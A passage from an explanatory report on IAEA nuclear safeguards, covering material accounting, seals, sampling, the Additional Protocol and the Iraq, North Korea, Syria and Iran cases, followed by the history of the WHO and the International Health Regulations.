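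More frequent accounts make a large, sudden removal much easier to detect, because the same plant handles about 670 kilograms in one month, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kilograms. They help less against a slow removal, because a scale that always reads slightly high makes the same error every month, and over a year these errors add up instead of cancelling out.

A state could exploit this uncertainty in two ways. It could keep honest records and take so little material that the loss looked like measurement error. Or it could falsify the records so that they balanced, for example by overstating how much material it had shipped or thrown away. Inspectors can catch the second method by taking their own measurements and comparing them with the operator's, but better arithmetic alone is not enough to catch the first.

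### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras make up for much of this gap because they do not depend on knowing the exact amount of material. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. On the next visit, they check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. Cameras record movements in places such as reactor halls and used-fuel ponds, and radiation detectors can register plutonium passing through a door or a pipe.

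In the 8-tonne plant, a loss of 8 kilograms would not show up in the yearly accounts. But someone would still have to carry the plutonium out through one of a limited number of exits. If cameras and detectors cover all of them, that person also has to defeat this equipment. The earlier check of the building's design matters because the equipment is little use if inspectors have missed an exit.

When a seal is broken or the recording has a gap, inspectors no longer know what happened in the meantime and have to measure the material again. The break or gap does not prove that anyone took material. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that the first task on a return to Iran would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements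 if the seals are intact, but otherwise they may have to reconstruct more than a year of accounts.

Most visits are routine inspections of declared plants, where inspectors check the accounting records, test items, take samples and service the cameras. They make ad hoc inspections to check a state's first declaration or material about to leave the country. The agency can also request a special inspection, including at undeclared sites, if it considers the state's information inadequate. It has almost never done so, partly because the request amounts to a public accusation.

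### Looking for undeclared material

All the methods described so far start from the state's own list. A government could keep perfect accounts for its declared plants while making bomb material elsewhere, as the agency learned in Iraq in 1991. In the following years, the agency began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

Nuclear work leaves dust, which inspectors collect through environmental sampling. They wipe walls, floors or equipment with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where analysts look for uranium or plutonium particles too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a particle depends on how it was made. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5 per cent, it needs to explain a particle enriched to 60 per cent. Cleaning the room seldom removes every trace. But the particle may have an innocent explanation, such as having come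 in on second-hand equipment, and it can be very hard to show when it arrived.

Satellite images cover places that inspectors cannot enter. Analysts can watch a building go up and look for signs of activity, such as traffic or cooling equipment. They cannot see inside the building, and a centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, can fit in an ordinary-looking hall or underground. Images are therefore more useful for deciding where to ask for access than for proving a violation.

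The main legal instrument for wider access is the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about parts of its nuclear industry that the basic agreement largely leaves out, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts and some kinds of nuclear waste. Inspectors may visit these places to check what the state has reported. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, which leaves the operator little time to hide equipment.

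The Protocol gives inspectors limited access, though people sometimes describe it as a right to go anywhere at any time. Away from nuclear sites, the agency usually needs a specific reason to request access, such as a contradiction between a state's declaration and a satellite image. The state can also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still settle the question that brought them there. The Protocol is also optional, and at the end of June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force, according to an IAEA report.

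### The yearly conclusion

At headquarters, analysts combine the inspection results with satellite images, trade data and published research. For each state with a comprehensive agreement, they work out the technical routes it could take to obtain one significant quantity. One route would be to divert used fuel, extract the plutonium secretly at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden one. The agency then concentrates its checks on the steps that matter most.

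The IAEA inspects some countries more intensively than others, which exposes it to accusations of bias. It says it uses a fixed list of six factors, such as a state's technical capabilities and record of cooperation, and assumes nothing about the government's intentions. This is a reasonable safeguard against favouritism, though someone still has to judge how cooperative a state has been.

Each year the agency publishes its conclusions, and their wording depends on what it had the power to check. The table gives the results for 2025 that Sada El-Balad reported.

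| Group of states | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
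| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 11 | No conclusion |
| States outside the NPT with agreements for particular items, such as India and Pakistan | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| The five recognised nuclear powers | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected plants stayed in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

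The agency treated the remaining state, Iran, separately. Three more states have joined the NPT but have not yet brought the required agreement into force, so the agency could not draw any conclusions about them.

The most important difference in the table is between "all" and "declared" in the first two rows. "Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" means that the agency found no sign that the state had diverted material it declared. This finding does not establish whether the declaration is complete. The agency says "all" only if it has also looked for undeclared nuclear material and activities across the whole country and found no sign of them. It calls this the broader conclusion and draws it only for states with an Additional Protocol in force.

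Even the broader conclusion means only that the agency has found nothing suspicious, which is weaker than proof that nothing exists. Once the agency has reached it, it can reduce some of its routine checks. The 63 states in the second row have accepted the Protocol but do not yet have the broader conclusion, because the agency has not finished evaluating them.

The 11 states in the fourth row declared little or no nuclear material and received an exemption from most inspections. The Board tightened the terms of this exemption in 2005, but these states have kept the original version. The agency says it can no longer draw a credible conclusion under those terms. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia changed their exemptions in 2025.

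### The Saudi text

Saudi Arabia's new arrangement with the United States shows what the IAEA loses without the Additional Protocol. In July 2026 the two governments announced a civil nuclear deal, which Congress has yet to approve. The deal does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, the two main ways of making bomb material. Saudi Arabia has recently accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has not signed the Protocol. Instead, the two governments sent the IAEA a separate text on inspections, which its Board approved in November 2026, according to diplomats in Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief*.

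Under this text, inspectors get "short notice access" to any place on a covered site, with at least two hours' notice if they are already there and at least 24 hours if they are not. This applies only to covered sites, whereas under the Protocol the agency could also ask for access to a suspicious building elsewhere in the country.

The text also includes a promise that enrichment and reprocessing will take place only at covered sites. That would make a secret plant easier to call a violation but no easier to find, because it would be built outside those sites. The agency could still study satellite images of the location and request a special inspection, a tool it has hardly ever used. The broader conclusion requires a Protocol in force, so the best yearly finding Saudi Arabia can receive is that its declared material remained in peaceful use.

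Grossi called the result "very satisfactory", while acknowledging that the Protocol would give more access. He argues that the text adds to the basic agreement. Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA* reports that the agency will receive information about, and access to, any Saudi sites for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, and that Saudi Arabia has volunteered for additional checks. These are real gains over a comprehensive agreement alone. But Reuters notes that Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General, a post he could not win if the United States opposed him, so he was not an entirely disinterested judge of the agreement.

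In July, Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, worried that the agency would have less authority to inspect suspicious undeclared sites, Kyunghyang Shinmun's *트럼프, 사우디 ‘우라늄 농축 허용’ 핵협정 추진* reported. The final text seems to confirm this. The concern is real because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. The United States has obtained stricter terms in the region before. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the agency's stronger inspections and gave up both enrichment and reprocessing.

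## What have nuclear inspections caught and missed?

IAEA inspectors have rarely been the first to discover a secret nuclear programme. Foreign intelligence services, exiles and new governments usually supplied the first lead, and the inspectors then worked out what had happened. Inspectors have been better at catching false statements about places they could enter.

Inspections can fail because inspectors miss a violation, because a government keeps them out, or because other governments do nothing about what they find. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors missed violations. North Korea was mainly a failure of enforcement, because inspectors caught a false declaration within months but nobody made the government correct it. In Iran, the problem since June 2025 has been access. Inspectors had measured the country's most highly enriched uranium before then, but they have not seen it since.

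### From the inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA's Statute makes every step from the inspectors' report to the Security Council compulsory. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, examined the eight main cases since 1991 and concluded that none had followed this path. His 2016 article, *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, gives some of the reasons. Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Comprehensive safeguards agreements do not use the word, and they oblige the Board to give a state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board's members are governments with allies to protect, and many would rather ask for more inspections than refer a case to the Council, where action can be vetoed.

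A non-compliance finding, the Board's formal decision that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, is therefore a political judgement about technical evidence. The table lists the main findings.

| Board's decision | State | Grounds | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | Iraq | Secret uranium enrichment | Condemned Iraq and demanded full access; a trade embargo was already in force |
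| June 1992 | Romania | Plutonium secretly separated under the communist government | None |
| April 1993 | North Korea | Refusal to let inspectors resolve a false declaration | Called on North Korea to comply, without sanctions |
| February 2003 | North Korea | Expulsion of inspectors | No sanctions until after the first nuclear test in 2006 |
| March 2004 | Libya | Secret enrichment programme | No measures |
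| September 2005, reported February 2006 | Iran | Undeclared enrichment work and uranium imports | Ordered Iran to stop enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
| June 2011 | Syria | Undeclared reactor | None |
| June 2025, reported September 2026 | Iran | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites | A meeting in October 2026, but no new measures |

Romania's new government itself revealed its predecessor's undeclared nuclear experiments. The IAEA Board reported Romania and Libya to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only", which Findlay reads as a signal that the Board wanted no action. South Korea and Egypt had also done undeclared nuclear work, and the Board closed both cases after a single report, without finding either country non-compliant. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Iran tried to exploit the agency's inconsistent reporting of such cases.

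### Programmes that inspectors missed

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in order. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site that the inspectors never entered. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors access far beyond the declared sites. American intelligence agencies told them where to look. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programme within days, and in September inspectors seized documents on bomb design.

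Iraq had also planned to misuse material that inspectors were checking. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared reactor fuel and make one bomb. The war stopped the work, and the agency learned of the plan only in 1995. Inspectors visited twice a year, which left enough time for such a scheme. Findlay's later book, *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*, examines how the agency's organisational culture may have contributed to its failure in Iraq. Governments responded to the discovery by negotiating the Additional Protocol.

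In 2003 the inspectors correctly disagreed with some powerful governments about Iraq. In March the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of renewed inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and found no revived programme either.

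While under comprehensive safeguards, Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, and inspectors did not notice. American and British intelligence tracked the network, and in October 2003 Italian authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, renounced its programme that December. The agency then checked the inventory, and its findings helped it trace the network's other customers.

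In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, Syria. The United States waited until April 2008 to tell the agency that the building had been an unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had removed the wreckage and put up a new building. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria blamed Israeli missiles for the particles and refused further visits to the site. The agency never demanded a special inspection, and in 2011 it concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

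Syria therefore involved all three kinds of failure. Inspectors did not find the reactor, they could not return to the site, and the Council took no action. Even so, a few dust samples provided useful evidence after the government had cleared the ground.

### Checking the past in South Africa and North Korea

South Africa and North Korea opened their nuclear industries to full inspection in the early 1990s, after years of unsupervised work. Inspectors had to establish how much bomb material each country had already made.

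South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined the NPT in July 1991. The IAEA had previously inspected a few of its plants, but not the one that enriched uranium for weapons. South Africa declared its remaining uranium without mentioning the bombs, and inspectors compared the declaration with years of operating records from the enrichment plant. The agency learned of the bombs from President F. W. de Klerk, who revealed them in March 1993, and not from its own inspections. The government then let inspectors examine the records of the dismantling and visit the former weapons buildings. They found no sign that any material was missing, and they could be fairly confident because South Africa had kept detailed records and wanted them to succeed.

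In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant and measured americium-241, which forms as one isotope of plutonium decays. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. The results pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had lied, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium it was hiding.

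American satellite images suggested that two undeclared sites held waste from this work, which might have supplied the missing figure. The agency requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision in June, but in 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about earlier fuel. A deal with the United States later that year froze the Yongbyon plants. Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. It left the treaty the next month and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

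Sanctions since then have not stopped North Korea's programme. According to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had been enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September. The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it has to follow the work from outside.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

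In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and found a large centrifuge plant under construction. Over the following months, they learned from sampling and questioning that Iran had been importing uranium and testing enrichment for years without telling the agency.

The United States wanted ElBaradei to call this "non-compliance", because the word would help send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and wanted to wait. Findlay recounts that ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who advised that he could choose his own terms. He wrote of "breaches" instead. The Board did not report Iran to the Council until February 2006, three and a half years after the exiles' announcement. Iran responded by ending its voluntary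 observance of the Additional Protocol, which reduced inspectors' access.

The UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. Iran kept building centrifuges. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another enrichment plant, at Fordow, which Iran had reported to the IAEA only days earlier.

On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It would store most of its centrifuges, rebuild the Arak reactor so it could not make much plutonium, and send most of its enriched uranium abroad. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to apply the Additional Protocol again. Inspectors could follow uranium from the mine onwards and monitor the production of centrifuge parts, which made a secret plant harder to supply.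 The sanctions would stay in place until the agency confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, which it did in January 2016.

The deal left some old questions open. In December 2015 the agency reported no credible sign of weapons work after 2009, and the Board closed the investigation even though Iran had not fully answered questions about its earlier work.

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. But Israel had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear files that January, and The Jerusalem Post argues that it proved Iran was still hiding the military side of its past work. Both claims can be true, since the agency was checking present limits and the archive mostly concerned earlier activities. The files later helped inspectors find traces of uranium in samples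 from old sites that Iran had never declared.

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits after the United States withdrew. In 2021 it ended the extra inspections and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. It also refused to let the agency replace cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, where sabotage had damaged the old ones. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras, an idea that Grossi called absurd.

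### The bombing and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites (News, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working.

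The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety by the end of June. A new Iranian law gave the Supreme National Security Council control over their return. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the arrangement void after Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal. Some inspections continued, and in January 2026 Grossi said that inspectors had been to all 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not hit, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*. They still could not enter Natanz, Fordow or the damaged parts of Isfahan.

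The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit some of its nuclear sites, though with lighter attacks than before. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which was not bombed. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant contained uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi has proposed a gradual return of inspectors. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

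### The missing uranium

Before the 2025 attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. At exactly 60 per cent, it would contain this much uranium-235:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg

The 265 kilograms amount to about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. Grossi usually says Iran could make about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and roughly 98 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent. A small hidden plant with working centrifuges could do the rest.

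At the end of November 2026, inspectors had not verified Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months, although they aim to check it monthly. One clue to its location is a satellite image from 9 June 2025 that shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. In April 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's best estimate was that most of the stock was still at Isfahan, with roughly 200 kilograms in the tunnels, according to WSOC-TV's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site*. He could not confirm that the agency's seals were still in place. dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that in October he told the Security Council the agency had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed plants. The agency can no longer assure other governments that Iran is not making a bomb, although none of this evidence shows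 that it is.

### Stonewalling or self-protection

On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They pointed out that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to inspections and that his staff were ready to return. Iran remains bound by its safeguards agreement. Grossi has also rejected the argument that a war zone is too dangerous for inspectors, noting that they have worked in Ukraine throughout the war.

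Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In a written statement, Iran argued that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and might use it for further attacks. The timing of the earlier attacks added to Iran's distrust. Israel began bombing the day after the Board's finding in 2025, and the 2026 war began two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Some Iranian officials accuse the agency of helping the attackers. Grossi told reporters he "vigorously" rejects that accusation, according to The National (2025).

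Iran has not proved that inspectors gave anyone targeting data, and Israel and the United States have their own satellites and spies. But its fear is plausible. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The agency now wants to know exactly where the enriched uranium is, and that information would also help someone plan an air strike. A government would behave in much the same way whether it was hiding uranium to build a bomb or to protect it from an attack.

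Iran's behaviour before and between the attacks is better evidence of its motives. It was already restricting inspectors in 2021, four years before the strikes, so the strikes cannot be the only reason for the restrictions. But it let inspectors into the undamaged plants between the two wars, which suggests that the attacks affect how much access it allows. Its argument is strongest for the places where the uranium may be, and weaker for undamaged plants that it opened in 2025 and has since closed.

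### A divided Security Council

The IAEA Board waited 15 months before it reported its June 2025 finding of Iranian non-compliance to the Security Council. It voted to do so on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger opposed and 8 abstentions. Votes against Iran rose from 19 in June 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September, although Findlay had observed that support for non-compliance findings was declining from case to case.

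A larger majority on the IAEA's board in Vienna does little to change what the UN Security Council will do. Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour write in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China are opposed. Russia and China could not block a Council meeting on 27 October, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but they can veto any new sanctions.

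The permanent members of the Security Council disagree about whether the old sanctions on Iran still apply. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A single veto could defeat that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. It could formally restore the sanctions without the consent of China and Russia, but it could not make them help with enforcement, and both countries reject the result. China's delegate told the Council that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to a United Nations transcript. In September 2026 both countries vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the Council's expert panel on Iran, Press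 TV reported.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed that the UN Security Council adopt a general resolution on non-compliance, together with a model protocol that would temporarily widen inspectors' powers in any state that broke its agreement (Goldschmidt, 2008). Setting the terms in advance would leave less room to bargain over each offender. But the five permanent members would have to accept the rules without knowing which of their allies they might later apply to.

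## How was the WHO built, and what can it require of states?

The WHO's rules on outbreaks grew out of a bargain that European governments began to negotiate in 1851. Each state would tell the others about dangerous diseases on its territory, and the others would limit the quarantines they imposed on its ships and goods. Governments have since accepted much stronger duties to report but have given up far less of their freedom to close their borders, so a country that reports an outbreak promptly still cannot count on fair treatment.

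### The sanitary conferences

After cholera spread from Asia into Europe around 1830, ports quarantined ships, passengers and cargo, often for weeks, under rules that differed from port to port. In 1851 twelve states each sent a doctor and a diplomat to Paris to agree on common rules. In six months of talks they drafted a convention, but so few governments ratified it that it had little effect.

The doctors could not agree whether cholera passed between people or arose from filth and bad air. Those who blamed bad air saw little point in quarantine. This view suited Britain, whose merchant fleet had much to lose from delays. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883–84. The first convention to take effect came in 1892, 41 years after the Paris meeting began, and covered only shipping through the Suez Canal. At Dresden in 1893, governments promised to notify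 one another of cholera outbreaks in exchange for limits on the measures other countries could take in response. Later conventions extended this arrangement to plague and yellow fever.

Governments in the Americas then founded a permanent sanitary bureau in Washington in 1902, and a mainly European group agreed in 1907 to open a permanent office in Paris to collect and circulate disease reports. After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a health organisation in Geneva. The United States belonged to the Paris office but not to the League, and it opposed a merger, so the Paris and Geneva bodies worked side by side until the Second World War.

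### A constitution and six regions

A conference wrote the WHO's Constitution in five weeks in the summer of 1946. The treaty took effect in April 1948, once the required 26 UN members had ratified it.

Every member has one vote in the Health Assembly, which sets policy and appoints the Director-General from the Executive Board's nominees. The Board prepares the Assembly's agenda and carries out its decisions. It can also authorise the Director-General to take urgent steps against an epidemic without waiting for the next Assembly.

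The WHO differs most from the IAEA in its regional structure. It has six regions: Africa, the Americas, South-East Asia, Europe, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific. The governments of each region sit on a regional committee. The Board appoints the regional director in agreement with that committee, which in practice makes the choice. The Director-General therefore does not pick the six people who run much of the WHO's work in member countries, whereas every IAEA inspector answers to a single Director General.

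This arrangement owes a lot to the bureau in Washington, which was 44 years old when the conference met. Governments in the Americas did not want to dissolve it, and the Constitution provided only for its gradual integration. The bureau, now called the Pan American Health Organization, serves as the WHO's office for the Americas but keeps its own constitution and budget. Regional autonomy gives governments a say in the WHO's work in their own region, but it complicates the chain of command when an emergency crosses regions.

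The WHO's Constitution has no clause on withdrawal. When the US Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues for the current year. The United States has since used that right.

### Rules that bind by silence

Conventions under Article 19 of WHO's *Constitution* bind only the states that accept them. Every member must still report within 18 months what it has done about a convention, and a member that has not accepted it must explain why. The Assembly has adopted two conventions, a tobacco treaty in 2003 and the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force because governments are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens, which they hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

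Articles 21 and 22 let the Assembly adopt regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out before a deadline. The opt-out rule matters because many governments have no strong view on quarantine law and might take years to ratify a treaty on it.

The drafters confined this power to five technical fields:

- quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease
- the naming of diseases and causes of death
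- standards for diagnostic procedures
- the safety, purity and potency of medicines in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of those medicines

The Assembly has used it only for the first two. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the older version of the rules, so the opt-out keeps nearly every state in the system but creates some confusion about which obligations states have to each other.

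### From six diseases to any threat

The Assembly adopted its first International Sanitary Regulations in 1951. They replaced many overlapping conventions with one text covering cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. Like the agreements from the sanitary conferences, they required governments to report these diseases and in return limited the measures that other countries could take against travellers and goods.

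In 1969 the Assembly revised the rules and renamed them the International Health Regulations (IHR). By 1981 it had cut the list of diseases that states had to report to cholera, plague and yellow fever. Doctors described the first cases of AIDS that year, but the Regulations did not require governments to report them. Even for the listed diseases, the WHO depended on official notifications, and governments that feared losing trade often sent none.

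The spread of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, in 2003 led governments to rewrite the International Health Regulations (IHR). The 2005 version, in force since June 2007, covers any event that might spread disease across borders, whatever its cause, rather than a fixed list of diseases. It also covers chemical and radioactive releases. If a notification concerns nuclear matters, the WHO must pass it to the IAEA immediately. Each state must keep an office, called a National IHR Focal Point, that the WHO can reach at any hour. It must also build "core capacities", such as laboratories and trained staff, within five years, with extensions of up to four more years. The new rules also let the WHO act on unofficial reports.

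### The amendments of 2024

COVID-19 led to the first major changes to the International Health Regulations since 2005. According to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), the process began in January 2022 with an American proposal that forty other members joined. Governments proposed more than 300 amendments. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

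The best-known change is a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". An infectious disease qualifies if it already meets the test for an ordinary international emergency and also satisfies all of these conditions:

- it is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
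- it calls for rapid, fair and closely coordinated action by whole governments and societies

Under the Regulations, a pandemic emergency triggers almost no duties beyond those of an ordinary international emergency. The label's main legal use will come under the Pandemic Agreement. Governments also rejected a proposal for an early alert, which might have been more useful because it would have let the WHO issue recommendations before an event became an emergency.

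The other amendments are similarly cautious. Developing countries wanted a new fund and firm commitments on access to vaccines, but they got a principle of "equity and solidarity", a duty on the WHO to help remove barriers to medical supplies, and a mechanism to coordinate existing sources of money. A new committee of all the parties will discuss how states carry out the rules, but it must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) lists the lack of "deep prevention" first among the main shortcomings of the 2005 rules. Deep prevention is stopping outbreaks before they start, for example by keeping animal viruses from infecting people. The amendments add prevention to the core capacities but mostly stay within the old framework. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*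 (2025) called the day they took effect a "milestone in global health governance", which somewhat overstates the change.

Eleven states rejected the changes before they took effect. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said they needed parliamentary approval first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected mainly on political grounds, above all national sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were on a slower timetable because they, like the Netherlands, had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines. WHO's overview *International Health Regulations* therefore lists the amended text as applying to 182 of 196 parties.

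New Zealand then rejected the 2024 amendments too. McLennan (2026) writes in *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* that the health minister said the country had not completed its domestic procedures, that the foreign minister gave a different reason, and that neither had asked the cabinet.

The American reversal was the most striking, since the United States had started the process and endorsed the result. Before the 2024 election, KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* noted that Republican lawmakers opposed supporting any amendments without wider reform of the WHO. The new administration sent its rejection in July 2025 (RNZ, 2025). The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" (Health Policy Watch, *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*).

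The text of the amended Regulations supports Tedros more than his critics. It defines the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and recognises each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The complaint about procedure is stronger. A 2022 amendment meant to speed up rule changes had cut the time for rejecting later ones from 18 months to 10, which left parliaments little time to debate them. That reform ended up dividing the states that follow the Regulations, as seven of the eleven rejections came from governments that gave this kind of reason.

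### The four questions

A government that learns of an outbreak uses a decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. The government must always report a case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, it answers four questions and must notify the WHO if the answer to any two is yes.

Suppose hospitals in a port city admit 14 people with severe pneumonia in ten days, and four die. Three of the patients are nurses who had cared for the others, and tests rule out influenza and the other usual causes.

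| Question | Evidence in the port city | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Four of the 14 patients have died, and hospital staff are falling ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Laboratories cannot find a known cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | The nurses' illness suggests that the disease passes between people, and the city has an international airport | Probably |
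| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Other countries may turn away ships and flights when they hear the news | Probably |

The first two answers are enough, so the government must report the cluster without waiting to identify the virus or prove that it has crossed a border.

The answers would be less clear if laboratories found *Legionella*, a bacterium that people breathe in from contaminated water systems and almost never pass on. The impact would still be serious, but the cause would be familiar and the risk of international spread low. The decision might then depend on whether foreign tourists were among the sick and whether their governments were likely to issue travel warnings. Officials have to make that judgement themselves, and they have an interest in the outcome. Under the last question, the prospect of lost trade counts as a reason to report, but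 it is also the main reason to stay silent.

National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A government can therefore meet both deadlines and still take three days to notify the WHO after the news reaches the capital. Local doctors may need much longer to notice that their cases are connected.

### From a rumour to an emergency

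If the government in this example keeps quiet, the WHO may still find out. Its staff search news reports and other public sources for signs of outbreaks, so they might see a warning that a doctor posts online. A traveller from the port might also fall ill in another country, which should then tell the WHO within 24 hours if it can.

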